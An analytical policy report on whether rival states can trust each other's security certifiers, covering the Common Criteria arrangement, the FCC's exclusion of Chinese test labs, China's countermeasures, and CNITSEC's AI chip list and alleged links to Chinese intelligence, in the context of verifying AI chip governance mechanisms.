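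The arrangement also limits how much members have to accept. The Common Criteria define seven evaluation assurance levels, EAL 1 to EAL 7, and laboratories examine more at each level. At EAL 2, a laboratory reads an outline of the design, tests the product's functions and tries simple attacks. The manufacturer does not have to open its source code or circuit design to the laboratory until EAL 4, and EAL 7 requires mathematical proofs about the design. The 2000 version of the arrangement covered certificates up to EAL 4. The 2014 version lowered the limit to EAL 2, according to *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA*, a guide from BSI, Germany's federal cybersecurity agency. Other members recognise a higher certificate only up to the limit.

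Members can get around the limit by jointly writing a collaborative protection profile, a detailed set of requirements for one type of product, and then recognising certificates based on it. Common Criteria's *News and Events* records that a technical community published one for dedicated security components in 2020 and released a proposed draft of a second version in 2024. A module that holds an AI chip's location key might fall into this category.

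Without a suitable profile, the limit would matter a great deal for AI chips, because a location key has to survive attackers with well-equipped laboratories. Evaluations against such attackers are routine for bank cards and go far beyond EAL 2. Even if an American laboratory spent a year attacking the module and found no way in, Germany, a close ally, would only have to recognise the certificate as if the laboratory had read an outline of the design and tried a few simple attacks.

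Members can refuse even certificates within the limit. They may decline one if recognising it would conflict with national, international or European law. They may also decline one for systems that handle classified information, but only for that use. If two members disagree about a certificate and talks fail, either can refuse to recognise it. The text is not legally binding in any country, and a member can leave by giving notice.

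Cyprus became the 36th member of the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement (CCRA) in August 2025. Common Criteria's *Members of the CCRA* lists 18 members that authorise certificates and 18 that only accept them. The United Kingdom is in the second group because it stopped issuing certificates in 2019, when its cybersecurity agency thought that evaluating individual products was becoming less relevant. China, Russia and Taiwan are not members. Any existing member, including the United States, could block China from joining. To issue certificates that other members recognise, China would also have to let foreign experts watch its certifiers at work.

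Some members of the recognition agreement are rivals. India authorises certificates and Pakistan, through its Ministry of Defence, is a consumer, so on paper Pakistan recognises Indian certificates up to EAL 2. Greece and Turkey are in the same position. Shared membership is weaker evidence of trust than it seems to be, because Pakistan can refuse Indian certificates for classified systems and does not have to buy Indian products. Rivals can apparently sign the same agreement if it commits them to very little.

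### Certification bodies inside intelligence agencies

Several members have put their certification bodies, or the offices that represent them in the arrangement, inside agencies that spy on foreign governments.

| Member | Role | Organisation | Where it sits |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Authorises | National Information Assurance Partnership | National Security Agency, in the Department of Defense |
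| Canada | Authorises | Canadian Centre for Cyber Security | Communications Security Establishment, the signals intelligence agency |
| Spain | Authorises | National Cryptologic Centre | National Intelligence Centre |
| Australia | Authorises | Australian Cyber Security Centre | Australian Signals Directorate |
| United Kingdom | Consumes | National Cyber Security Centre | GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency |
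| Greece | Consumes | Cyber Directorate | National Intelligence Service |

The agencies that certify products have the expertise to do so, but they may also want to exploit a product that a foreign government buys. The National Security Agency, which designed the Clipper chip, now houses the body that authorises American certificates. A Chinese regulator worried about hidden functions in an American chip would give such a certificate little weight.

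Other members have kept more distance. A private company, TrustCB, runs the Dutch scheme, and an agency that promotes information technology runs Japan's. American officials could object in the same way to the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center, which Western researchers have linked to China's Ministry of State Security.

### A Huawei product with a Spanish certificate

A company from outside the member states can get a recognised certificate by taking its product to a laboratory in a member state. Huawei did this in Spain, where the national certification body certified the software of the company's 5G base stations in 2020 at EAL 4, with an additional requirement about how the company fixes flaws. A foreign buyer who relied on this certificate would have to trust a laboratory that Huawei had paid and a Spanish intelligence agency that had checked the laboratory's work,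 but not any Chinese evaluator.

Other members have to recognise the certificate only up to EAL 2, plus the requirement about fixing flaws. They do not have to recognise the examination of Huawei's source code, the part a suspicious buyer would care about most, because EAL 4 requires it and EAL 2 does not.

Closer partners have agreed to recognise certificates at higher assurance levels. BSI's *European recognition of Information Technology Security Evaluation Criteria (ITSEC)/Common Criteria (CC) certificates* describes a separate European agreement under which Germany has recognised older certificates from France, Britain and the Netherlands up to EAL 7. Germany could recognise a French EAL 7 certificate in full, while the United States could recognise it only as EAL 4, the limit at the time. States thus appear to base how much they recognise on how much they trust each other, even when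 the laboratory and its report are the same.

The United States has barred new Huawei equipment from its market regardless of any certificate. Even if American officials had all believed the Spanish finding, it would have made little difference, because they worry about what Huawei might put into a later version of the software on the Chinese government's orders. The certificate states only that one version met certain requirements when the laboratory examined it, and examining that version cannot settle what a later one will contain.

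### Laboratories that manufacturers choose and pay

Huawei could choose its laboratory because manufacturers normally choose who evaluates their products. Ross Anderson, a security engineer at the University of Cambridge, criticised this arrangement in *Why Information Security Is Hard* (2001). Under an older American scheme, government staff evaluated products at public expense. Once manufacturers paid, Anderson argued, they would look for the laboratory that asked the fewest questions, charged the least or finished soonest. In 2008 he, Saar Drimer and Steven Murdoch showed how criminals could tap two approved, widely used payment terminals to steal card details and PINs. They blamed both the terminals' design and the certification process, including its incentives.

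Honest laboratories also miss flaws, so broken products alone cannot prove that payment corrupts laboratories. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues published better evidence in 2013, from an experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally hired and paid their own auditors. For about half of 473 factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report a polluting factory as compliant. The researchers introduced the changes together, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed.

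Defenders of the Common Criteria cite the certification body as a safeguard. It licenses the laboratories, monitors their evaluations and can refuse to issue a certificate, and its counterparts abroad check its work. These safeguards should work reasonably well against a laboratory that cuts corners to please a customer, provided the certification body looks closely enough to notice. They are less effective if the certification body itself wants the product to pass.

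Checkers can overlook crude fraud, as a case from radio testing shows. The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates radio devices, investigated SLG-CPC, a laboratory in Dongguan, China. The FCC's *In Latest ‘Bad Labs’ Move, Chairman Carr Announces Enforcement Action* (2026) reports that 33 device approvals had apparently relied on identical test reports, often for entirely different products. SLG-CPC admitted submitting falsified reports and blamed inadequate procedures among its review staff.

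Under the FCC's system, an accreditor must assess such a laboratory at least every two years, and a certification body reviews its reports before approving a device. Neither check had stopped the copied reports. The FCC could see that the reports matched because it had them for many products, while a certification body that handled only one product would have had nothing to compare. Parties to an AI treaty could make the same comparison by keeping all evaluation reports in one place, though chip makers would object to storing so many of their secrets together.

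They could also assign laboratories at random and pay them from a common fund, as in Gujarat. This would remove a laboratory's reason to please Nvidia, but a government could still give the laboratory orders, and the conflict over the FCC's programme has mostly been about governments.

### How the FCC and China withdrew recognition

Laboratories, rather than the FCC itself, test devices such as telephones and routers. They measure a device's radio emissions to check, for example, that it does not interfere with other equipment or expose users to too much radiation. A certification body then reviews the results and approves the device. According to the FCC's *Promoting the Integrity and Security of Telecommunications Certification Bodies, Measurement Facilities* (2026), there were 39 certification bodies, with 23 in the United States, 16 in seven countries that have mutual recognition agreements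 with it, and none in China.

Until 2015, the FCC accepted tests only from laboratories in the United States and countries with mutual recognition agreements, a policy it has proposed to restore (FCC, 2026). By 2024, laboratories in the United States tested 3.6% of newly approved devices, and those in agreement countries tested another 12.5%. Laboratories elsewhere, above all in China, tested the remaining devices, about 84% of the total.

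Those laboratories were subject to some American oversight. Only three accreditors, all based in the United States, could approve laboratories in China for the FCC's programme, and certification bodies outside China reviewed the laboratories' results. The accreditors checked whether a laboratory could measure radio signals correctly. But the FCC, which had begun to ask who could give the laboratories orders, noted that accreditors do not consider national security or the other aspects of trustworthiness that concerned it.

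On 22 May 2025 the FCC (2025) adopted its first rule against what it calls "bad labs". The rule bars laboratories, certification bodies and accreditors that a "prohibited entity" owns, controls or directs. Prohibited entities include governments that the Commerce Department lists as foreign adversaries, such as China's, and companies on several other federal lists. A stake of 10% counts as ownership, and a laboratory must report any stake of 5% or more. The rule applied to all the organisations the FCC recognised. *Costs of Bad Labs Rules Should Be Minimal FCC Says* (Communications Daily, 2025) puts their number at 706.

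By the end of April 2026, 23 laboratories had lost their recognition or failed to obtain or renew it. Some, such as the State Radio Monitoring Center's laboratory, were plainly part of the Chinese state. But an American partner evidently did not make a laboratory acceptable to the FCC, since its list also includes joint ventures between the state-owned inspection group CCIC and three Western testing organisations: UL of the United States, CSA of Canada and TÜV Rheinland of Germany.

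On 30 April 2026 the FCC went further and created a faster procedure for new kinds of devices tested in "Trusted Test Labs", which it defined as laboratories in the United States or in economies that have agreed to treat American laboratories equally. It also ordered changes to the sampling of products already on sale, required laboratories to disclose where their staff work, and set up a confidential channel for reporting violations. It proposed to stop recognising all laboratories in countries without such an agreement, whoever owned them. China's Ministry of Commerce objected the next day, according to China Daily's *China opposes US curbs on test and certification, telecom sectors* (2026).

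China responded on 5 August, when its commerce ministry (MOFCOM) announced countermeasures against the FCC's restrictions and against American import bans over alleged forced labour. Two of them concerned testing and certification. One suspended follow-up factory inspections by US-based certification bodies under the China Compulsory Certification (CCC) system. Products in certain categories need a CCC certificate before they can be sold in China, and inspectors later return to the factory to check that production still conforms. Xinhua's *China suspends CCC follow-up inspections by U.S.-based certification bodies* (2026) puts the number of product types covered at 106.

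The American bodies had only a small part in this system, carrying out follow-up inspections for certification bodies that the Chinese government had designated. Wu and Leung (2026), in *‘No choice but to take necessary countermeasures’*, explain that American manufacturers will now have to hire auditors based outside the United States or use other non-American bodies. This will take time and money but does not close the Chinese market to them.

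In the other measure, China banned all organisations and individuals on its territory from dealing with a single laboratory, Compliance Testing LLC of Mesa, Arizona. According to Xinhua's *China places U.S. firm Compliance Testing LLC on countermeasure list* (2026), it did so because the company had "assisted and supported" the FCC in measures that endanger China's sovereignty, security and development interests. The announcement did not describe this help or accuse the laboratory of a false result.

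On 29 October the FCC voted unanimously to adopt the location rule it had proposed in April (Neenan, 2026, *FCC Votes to Block Chinese Labs from Testing U.S. Equipment*). From 1 December 2028 the FCC will no longer recognise laboratories, certification bodies or accreditors in China and other economies it considers non-reciprocal. Chinese laboratories tested more than 82% of the devices newly approved in 2025. Laboratories in the United States tested about 4%, according to FCC chairman Brendan Carr in *FCC bans Chinese labs from testing US electronics* (2026). If the number of devices stays the same, laboratories outside China will have to test more than five times as many as they do now.

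China called on Washington to withdraw the decision immediately. Xinhua's *China urges U.S. to revoke FCC restrictions on China-based testing, certification bodies* (2026) quotes the commerce ministry as saying that China had repeatedly proposed talks on a mutual recognition agreement and that the American side had responded negatively. This is the Chinese government's account, published by its own news agency. The ministry also threatened further measures.

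### Ownership, location and reciprocity as signs of dishonesty

The American rules exclude laboratories based on who owns them, where they are, and whether their governments treat American laboratories equally. The FCC can exclude a laboratory on any of these grounds without showing that the laboratory has falsified a result or leaked a secret.

An owner can influence a laboratory by appointing managers, setting budgets and asking for favours, and the extent of that influence depends on the size of the stake and the rights attached to it. The FCC's rule takes little account of this, as its most recent withdrawal shows. *FCC Removes Chinese Lab From Device Testing Program Over State-Owned Stake* (D'Attaray, 2026) describes a laboratory in Shenzhen of which the Swiss testing company SGS owned 85% through a subsidiary and a Chinese state company owned 15%. SGS's subsidiary appointed seven of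 the ten directors and chose the general manager. The laboratory argued that the state company did not control it, but the FCC withdrew recognition on 13 November 2026 because the state company's stake exceeded 10%.

The FCC stopped accepting measurements that this laboratory made after 13 November but still accepted earlier ones. If it had believed that the state company was causing false results, it would have had good reason to reopen the approvals based on them. The decision makes more sense as a precaution against future interference or theft.

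The ownership rule also misses dishonest laboratories that have no prohibited owner. SLG-CPC, which admitted to falsified reports, was not among the 23 laboratories on the FCC's list. The agency acted against it because of the contents of its reports.

A laboratory's location is a poor guide to whether it commits ordinary fraud, because so much of the industry is in China. In a hypothetical example, 2% of laboratories falsify results, and 95% of the falsifiers and 80% of the honest laboratories are in China. Learning that a laboratory is in China then raises the probability that it falsifies results from 2% to about 2.4%. Any other trait that most honest laboratories share would also raise the estimate very little.

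Location is better evidence of which government can pressure a laboratory. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to support state intelligence work, and a private laboratory in Shenzhen would find it hard to refuse. The FCC used similar reasoning in favour of American laboratories, writing that they are subject to American law and that the authorities can compel them to answer its inquiries. Beijing could cite the same powers as a reason to distrust those laboratories.

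The FCC also raised concerns about confidentiality. Carr said that laboratories often see sensitive information about products months before release and might steal intellectual property. The worry is reasonable, but the FCC supported it with a weak example. It cited reports that Apple's executives were stunned in April 2018 by how quickly Huawei, Oppo and Vivo had imitated the iPhone X. The phone had by then been on sale for about five months, so competitors could have bought one, and the passage does not connect the imitation to any laboratory.

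Whether a country has a reciprocal agreement is the least informative of the three. The FCC lists agreements with Nicaragua, Cambodia and Bangladesh, among others, and treats laboratories in reciprocal economies as trusted, but a Swiss-controlled laboratory in Shenzhen does not qualify. If the United States had accepted China's proposal and signed an agreement, this objection to Chinese laboratories would have disappeared without any change in their staff, owners or results.

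Reciprocity has some connection with accountability. Under a mutual recognition agreement, a foreign authority vouches for each laboratory it designates, and the FCC's agreements give the United States procedures for contesting a certification body's competence. But its main purpose is fair access to markets, and the American complaint about access was partly justified. Laboratories in China tested most of the devices approved for the American market, while American bodies took part in China's compulsory certification mainly as subcontractors for factory visits.

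The long transition is also hard to reconcile with a belief that Chinese results are false. The FCC will keep accepting tests from most Chinese laboratories until December 2028. It may have had no alternative, because there are few laboratories elsewhere, but a regulator convinced that four-fifths of its test results were unreliable would probably have started retesting devices.

China's measures are no better as evidence of dishonesty, because the suspension of factory inspections depends on where an inspector is based. *贸易相关措施与法律服务周报* (2026), a weekly bulletin from a trade promotion centre in Shenzhen (深圳市商务发展促进中心), reprinted commentary suggesting that the suspension would stop Americans from using site visits to obtain sensitive data such as the firmware of power inverters. The commentary did not explain how inspectors who visit American manufacturers would obtain Chinese firmware. It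 also described the suspension as a reciprocal countermeasure that would raise American brands' costs in China.

China's ban on Compliance Testing could damage honesty more than any of the ownership rules, because it gives evaluators a reason to keep quiet about what they find. China punished the laboratory for helping the FCC, the regulator in the laboratory's own country. Other laboratories with customers in China may now hesitate to give the FCC evidence of fraud by a Chinese competitor.

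### From radio tests to security evaluation

The withdrawals do not affect who may evaluate a governance mechanism, because all of these rules concern radio and product-safety testing. An FCC-recognised laboratory would not try to extract a location key from an AI chip or look for a hidden shutdown command. The manufacturer of a processor without a radio transmitter can usually declare compliance itself, without using a recognised laboratory.

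The withdrawals are discouraging for mutual recognition of security evaluations, because radio tests require much less trust. If the FCC doubts a laboratory's measurements, it can have another laboratory test a second phone of the same model. Certification bodies already retest samples of products on sale. A rival who wanted to repeat the examination of an AI chip would need confidential design files, months of work and more chips to destroy.

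However, this comparison can exaggerate the difficulty. The FCC openly wants to move testing back to the United States, and the Chinese government accuses it of "onshoring" the business. No country has a comparable industry to win back in evaluating governance mechanisms. The FCC could also exclude Chinese laboratories without China's consent, because it alone decides who may test devices for the American market. Under an AI treaty, each side would need an evaluator that both accepted before it could get its mechanisms into the other's data centres.

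Confidentiality would be a greater problem for AI chips than for phones. A phone's design loses much of its secrecy once the phone is on sale, whereas an AI chip's circuit designs stay valuable for years. If American officials will not let a partly Chinese-owned laboratory see a phone a few months before its release, they are unlikely to let one study the security module of Nvidia's newest processor.

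The ownership rule would also be a problem for a joint laboratory, which rivals who distrust each other's evaluators might set up with half the shares and half the staff each. A 50% stake held by the Chinese state would be five times the FCC's threshold for disqualification, and UL's joint venture with CCIC has already lost its recognition. The threshold does not apply to security evaluation, but Congress or the Commerce Department could easily copy it into a law on AI chips. A treaty that relied on a joint laboratory would need an explicit exemption.

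Another of China's August measures, an investigation into imported office printers and copiers that run foreign system software, bears more directly on security evaluation. According to the announcement, as reproduced in the Shenzhen bulletin, software counts as foreign if a foreign person or company developed, tested or maintained it. Read literally, this definition would cover a Chinese company's printer software even if an American laboratory had only tested it. If China applied the definition to AI chips, evaluation by a foreign laboratory could itself become a reason for suspicion.

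A recognition agreement for AI chips would have to survive disputes unrelated to chips. China announced its measures against American certifiers together with controls on drone exports, partly in response to American import bans over forced labour. The parties could reduce this risk by agreeing that neither may withdraw recognition from a laboratory without evidence of a wrong result, a leak or a refusal to let others check its work. The FCC had such evidence against SLG-CPC, whose reports anyone could compare. A state that suspected a rival's laboratory of planning a betrayal would usually have no such evidence, and might not be willing to give up its right to act on suspicion.

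## China's certification bodies and their assessment of AI chips

The Chinese laboratories that the FCC has excluded measure radio signals. Other Chinese organisations evaluate the security of chips and software, and on 26 May 2026 two of them published China's first list of approved AI chips. The China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center (CNITSEC) leads this work. It also collects software vulnerabilities, and there is good evidence that it belongs to the Ministry of State Security (MSS), China's civilian intelligence service.

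### Who evaluates, certifies and accredits

| Organisation | Main role |
|---|---|
| CNITSEC | Evaluates products and systems, issues certificates, analyses vulnerabilities |
| National Secrecy Science and Technology Evaluation Center | Evaluates technology for handling state secrets; publishes the AI chip list jointly with CNITSEC |
| China Cybersecurity Review Technology and Certification Center (CCRC, formerly ISCCC) | Certifies security products, services and management systems |
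| Certification and Accreditation Administration (CNCA) | Writes certification rules and oversees accreditation |
| State Cryptography Administration | Regulates commercial cryptography and approves the bodies that assess it |

Much of this structure resembles that of other countries. atsec's *Update on the IT Security Standards in China* explains that CNCA authorises a national accreditation service, which assesses laboratories against ISO/IEC 17025, the usual international standard. In 2010 the service accredited the Chinese branch of atsec, an international evaluation company, so a laboratory with a foreign parent can qualify. CNCA also writes detailed rules for particular products, and its notice No. 14 of 2023 revised those for critical network equipment and specialised cybersecurity products.

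The cryptography regulator could also have some authority over AI chips, since a location check depends on a secret key. The State Cryptography Administration's Order No. 3 of 2023 requires operators of important networks to protect them with commercial cryptography and to have its use assessed regularly. Only bodies the regulator has approved may issue the results.

CNITSEC combines the roles of laboratory and certification body, which most countries separate. Its staff evaluate a product, a panel of experts reviews their report, and CNITSEC then issues the certificate itself.

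A 2017 CNITSEC white paper calls the centre an independent third party that represents no commercial organisation's interests, and a 2024 CNITSEC guide describes it as evaluating information security on behalf of the state. These statements are compatible because CNITSEC claims independence from companies, not from the government. That might reassure a Chinese bank worried about a dishonest supplier, but it does not address an American official's concern about the Chinese government's influence.

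### The Chinese version of the Common Criteria

CNITSEC grades the security of products under a voluntary national standard, GB/T 18336. According to CNITSEC's white paper on this service, *信息技术产品分级评估业务白皮书* (2017), the standard is identical to ISO/IEC 15408, the international edition of the Common Criteria. It has the same seven assurance levels, and the products it covers include chips.

The applicant submits the product and its documents. From EAL 4 upwards, it also submits the source code of the security functions. Evaluators take a sample of the manufacturer's tests, redesign them and run them again. They also try to break into the product, and from EAL 3 they visit the manufacturer when the work is about 70% complete. CNITSEC estimates 40 working days for an ordinary product at EAL 2, 90 at EAL 4 and 120 at EAL 5.

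If the evaluators find a technical problem, the applicant can pay for a retest or give up the contract. CNITSEC publishes the names of products that pass, so a manufacturer can fail and withdraw without buyers learning of it.

The white paper argues that the shared standard and methods give its results a basis for international recognition. A foreign reader can learn from them which questions the evaluators should have asked. But China has not gone through the Common Criteria arrangement's shadow certification, so an American official who received a Chinese EAL 4 certificate could not tell how hard the evaluators had tried to break the product.

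Chinese manufacturers that want foreign customers often go to foreign certifiers instead. atsec lists Huawei phones with Italian certificates and Oppo phones with Swedish ones. 中华网's *三未信安取得FIPS 140-3 Level 3认证，全球化布局再落关键一子* (2026) carries an announcement by the Chinese company Sansec that NIST had certified its hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device for storing cryptographic keys. The certificate is at Level 3 of FIPS 140-3, an American standard that at this level includes demanding requirements for physical protection. Sansec announced it in August 2026, the month China suspended factory inspections by American certifiers. Despite the dispute over laboratories, an American agency was still willing to certify a Chinese security device, provided its own programme had evaluated it.

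Foreign governments have been much less willing to let Chinese bodies judge their companies' products. In 2008 China announced that 13 kinds of security product, including firewalls and secure operating systems, would need China Compulsory Certification (CCC) from May 2009. The United States, the European Union and Japan objected, partly because manufacturers might have to show Chinese laboratories their source code. China limited the requirement to products sold to the government and postponed it until May 2010, when it took effect. This protected foreign companies' private sales in China, but neither side agreed to accept the other's certificates.

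### The first list of AI chips

The list of 26 May 2026 belongs to a different programme, the "secure and reliable" assessment (安全可靠测评, or "Anke" for short). CNITSEC and the secrecy centre had previously used it for processors, operating systems and databases. *China Debuts First AI Chip Security List, Naming Huawei and Alibaba* (Li, 2026) reports that nine chips for training and running AI models passed, all at Level I, and that the results are valid for three years.

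| Maker | Chips at Level I |
|---|---|
| HiSilicon (Huawei) | Ascend 310, Ascend 910 |
| T-Head (Alibaba) | Zhenwu M530, Zhenwu M890 |
| Biren | Biren 166 |
| Hygon | DCU-3G |
| Iluvatar CoreX | KCC-V100X |
| MetaX | MXC600 |
| Moore Threads | PH100 |

Level I is the lowest grade. The well-known chip makers Cambricon, Enflame and Kunlunxin, Baidu's chip company, were missing from the May list. An anonymous source told the South China Morning Post that companies choose whether to submit their products, according to Tom's Hardware's *China adds homegrown AI chips to 'secure and reliable' procurement list*. Cambricon had been on a separate state procurement list the previous December, so its absence in May is only weak evidence of a security problem.

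Kunlunxin's M100 chip passed at Level I in the next round, in which Huawei's Ascend 950 reached Level II. 中华网's *银河麒麟高级服务器操作系统V11 SP1通过安全可靠测评II级评定* (2026), a software supplier's notice, dates that round to 20 September. Kunlunxin may not have applied in time for the May list, or it may have failed and fixed something, but the published lists don't show which.

A listing helps a manufacturer sell to the Chinese state. Tom's Hardware describes the list as a de facto procurement catalogue for government agencies, companies owned by the central government and other buyers covered by Xinchuang, China's campaign to replace Western technology in sensitive systems. DIGITIMES's *China clears 9 domestic AI chips for state procurement* (2026) makes the weaker claim that the assessment is an increasingly important reference for such buyers.

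China's procurement rules for operating systems show how this can work. 财政部、工业和信息化部's *操作系统政府采购需求标准（2023年版）* (2023), a standard from the finance and industry ministries, obliges some public bodies to require products that meet the assessment's criteria and lets others omit that requirement. During bidding, a supplier only has to promise in writing that its product meets the tender's requirements. The buyer cannot test the product or demand a test report at that stage, but it can send the delivered product to a qualified laboratory if necessary. If China applied similar rules to AI chips, many agencies would rely on CNITSEC's verdict without examining a chip themselves.

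### Security and domestic origin

The official criteria cover much more than resistance to attack. The trial guide of March 2024 covers core technology, security safeguards and sustainable development from research to after-sales maintenance, according to Digital Policy Alert's summary, *Adopted CNITSEC Safety and Reliability Assessment Work Guide for IT Products (Trial)*. MLex's *Huawei, Alibaba AI chips clear China security assessment* (2026) gives similar criteria for the May round and adds that assessors judge developers as well as products.

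Only the security safeguards clearly concern whether an attacker could compromise a chip. The other criteria largely concern whether the company controls its technology and can keep supplying and maintaining it. The single grade does not show how a chip scored on each criterion.

Domestic origin seems to matter a lot at the higher levels. IT168's *从安全可靠测评名单，看国产处理器真实水位* (2026), a trade journalist's commentary on the September list, says that under a newer version of the guide, assessors for Level III, the top grade, consider whether the key steps of design, development and production took place in China, whether the company respects intellectual property and has disclosed known risks, and whether supply can continue. The article wrongly says that AI chips first had their own category in September, so its account of the guide may also contain errors.

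Its author wonders whether Hygon's general-purpose processors, now at Level II, could pass the Level III check on domestic production, because they rely on a licence for x86, the American design family used by Intel and AMD. If they could not, a foreign licence could keep a processor at a lower grade even if no one had found a way to attack it.

CNITSEC used to sell a separate test of a product's origin. Its *信息技术产品自主原创测评业务白皮书* (2017) describes an "independent originality" evaluation in which staff inspected the company and analysed the source code for signs that it came from elsewhere. The evaluation took about 50 working days. Its stated aims included supporting innovative Chinese companies and making products for national security more secure and controllable.

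Treating a chip's origin as part of its security is reasonable from Beijing's point of view. The United States has cut off Chinese access to advanced chips, so relying on a foreign supplier puts Chinese computing at risk. No laboratory can prove that a distrusted designer left out every backdoor, and buying from a trusted designer is easier than seeking such proof. This reasoning does not help an American verifier, who distrusts the Chinese designer. If every step of design and production took place in China, the verifier also has fewer chances to learn what the chip contains from a foreign factory or supplier.

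The criteria could complicate a treaty. Suppose American and Chinese engineers jointly developed a security module for reporting a chip's location, and Huawei put it in its chips. Because of the foreign contribution, those chips might lose their grade and, with it, their sales to the Chinese state. The parties would need to agree that the module does not count against a chip's domestic origin.

### The evidence that CNITSEC belongs to the intelligence service

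The best evidence linking CNITSEC to the Ministry of State Security (MSS) concerns Wu Shizhong, a former director of the centre. Kozy's *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission* (2022) cites Chinese state documents from 2009 to 2013 as showing that Wu also headed the ministry's technical branch, the 13th Bureau, and says the bureau formed CNITSEC in 1998. Recorded Future's *China's Cybersecurity Law Gives the Ministry of State Security Unprecedented New Powers* reports that Wu identified himself with the ministry as recently as January 2016, and cites an academic book that says the MSS runs the centre.

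Other evidence is weaker. Recorded Future mentions an American diplomatic cable from 2009, but the cable reports only a belief that China may use vulnerabilities from CNITSEC's work in intelligence operations. Kozy writes that CNITSEC probably began picking out valuable flaws in 2003, when Microsoft gave it access to source code under an agreement with the Chinese government. The access is well documented, but Kozy is inferring what CNITSEC did with it.

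Recorded Future and Kozy also have interests of their own. Recorded Future sells intelligence about hackers, and Kozy, who used to work for the FBI, founded a company in the same field. Recorded Future also wrongly says that the Department of Homeland Security runs the US national vulnerability database. NIST, part of the Commerce Department, runs it. But others can check the record of Wu's two posts, which would be hard to explain if CNITSEC were separate from the ministry.

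Recorded Future notes that CNITSEC has never officially acknowledged a relationship with the MSS. CNITSEC's chief engineer, Wang Jun, said in 2017 that professional third parties would carry out China's national security reviews of technology, and confirmed that the government had approved CNITSEC to do so. The documents about Wu are at least ten years old, so the arrangement may have changed. Even if it has, the National Intelligence Law would still require CNITSEC to help the MSS when asked.

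### Whether an evaluator that collects vulnerabilities will use them

An evaluator that works for an intelligence service has a reason to keep some of the flaws it finds secret, because a flaw is useful for spying only until the product's owner fixes it. A certifier, however, is supposed to get flaws fixed. Another CNITSEC guide from 2024 lists both vulnerability analysis and product testing among the centre's functions. CNITSEC also runs the China National Vulnerability Database of Information Security (CNNVD), which collects reports of flaws from researchers and companies.

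Chinese law has since increased the supply of such reports. Rules in force since September 2021 require providers of network hardware and software in China to report a vulnerability in their products to the industry ministry within two days of learning of it. In 2023 Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso wrote for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, that a government sharing arrangement passes these reports to organisations including an office of the MSS's 13th Bureau. The official purpose of the rules is to get flaws repaired quickly, but a manufacturer can rarely fix a flaw in two days, so the ministry would often learn about it while it could still be exploited.

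The best-known attempt to find evidence that CNITSEC uses vulnerabilities predates these rules. In *China's Ministry of State Security Likely Influences National Network Vulnerability Publications*, a study for Recorded Future, Moriuchi and Ladd (2017) compared CNNVD with the American database, using 17,940 vulnerabilities disclosed between September 2015 and September 2017. On average, CNNVD listed a flaw 13 days after disclosure, while the American database took 33 days.

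Moriuchi and Ladd then looked for exceptions and found 268 flaws that the American database had listed within six days but CNNVD had taken more than 28 days to list. About 43% of these were high-severity, compared with about a third of all flaws. They suggest that the MSS held back the serious ones while it judged their usefulness for spying. However, the American database lists severe flaws faster than others, so a sample of flaws it listed quickly would contain a larger share of severe ones even if CNNVD's delays were random.

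They also examined 32 flaws exploited by malware that they linked to Chinese hacking groups. CNNVD was first to list only one of the 32, compared with 43% of flaws normally. This is weak evidence of deliberate delay, because they found a similar pattern in 13 flaws exploited by the Equation Group, hackers associated with America's National Security Agency (NSA). CNNVD was first for only two of those, though the MSS had no obvious reason to protect American operations. The difference between the two groups could be chance. If the three flaws that CNNVD listed first had been scattered at random among the 45, at least two would have fallen among the 13 American-linked flaws about one time in five. The American database may be quick to list flaws that attract a lot of attention. CNNVD had also listed 30 of the 32 within six days, which would have given hackers little extra time.

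Comparisons between flaws that one company disclosed on the same day are more persuasive. When Cisco published several in April 2017, CNNVD listed the low-severity ones after 42 days and the others after 148. Moriuchi and Ladd found a similar pattern for Microsoft and Linux, and in the cases they compared closely, CNNVD's late entries contained no extra analysis that might explain the wait. But Moriuchi and Ladd drew all three groups from flaws they had already selected for long delays.

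They also describe two cases. In the first, CNNVD took 57 days to list a flaw in Microsoft Office while a suspected Chinese group was using it against financial analysts in Russia and Central Asia. Those analysts could have learned of the flaw from Microsoft, which had already issued a fix, so the delay would have done little to help the hackers. The second case fits the theory better. Software from the Shanghai company Adups secretly sent users' text messages and contacts to a server in China, and CNNVD listed it 236 days after the American database did. Most of the affected phones were in China, where people were more likely to rely on CNNVD.

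The study gives some reason to think that CNNVD treated serious flaws differently, but it does not show that CNITSEC exploits what it learns as an evaluator. The study covered only flaws that were already public. The danger for an AI chip is that an evaluator finds a flaw nobody else knows about and tells only its own government, which the dates in a public database would not reveal.

Kozy cites a closer case, in which a hacking group that worked for the MSS used a flaw a month before the Chinese company Qihoo 360 was publicly credited with discovering it. He treats this as confirmation of the timing study. The timing is suspicious, but the hackers could have found the flaw themselves, and the case does not involve a product that CNITSEC was certifying.

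### The same argument applied to American certifiers

Most of the case against CNITSEC rests on its incentives, and American certifiers have similar ones. The NSA, which houses the American Common Criteria scheme, also hacks foreign governments. Recorded Future acknowledges that the NSA did not warn Microsoft of the flaws behind its ETERNAL hacking tools before a group called the Shadow Brokers obtained the tools. This is better evidence of an agency keeping flaws for its own use than anything in the timing study.

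Recorded Future sees two important differences. The NSA does not control the American vulnerability database and did not remove these flaws from it, whereas the MSS can decide what CNNVD publishes. American intelligence agencies are also not allowed to use the American database's unpublished research, while the MSS can use CNNVD's. The first difference is real but matters little for evaluation, because an agency can keep quiet about a flaw it has found without running a public database. The second depends on American officials following their own rules, and Beijing cannot check whether they do.

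NIST, which runs the programme that certified Sansec's module, is not an intelligence agency, but it has also given Beijing a reason for doubt. In 2006 it approved a random number generator that the NSA had promoted. NIST withdrew its recommendation in 2014, after leaked documents led many cryptographers to conclude that the generator contained an NSA backdoor.

The United States has published a procedure for deciding which flaws its agencies should disclose, and American companies can challenge government orders in court. Chinese companies and laboratories are much less able to refuse such orders. A neutral party might weigh these differences, which may make abuse less likely in the United States, but they would not help a Chinese official decide whether a particular NSA-backed certificate had been issued honestly.

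### What an American verifier could use

The Chinese government relies on CNITSEC's verdicts when it buys chips for its own agencies. If CNITSEC approved a chip that American spies could easily break into, the government would be among the victims. It therefore has good reason to want honest answers about how vulnerable chips are to foreign attacks, although it may also want to promote Chinese companies.

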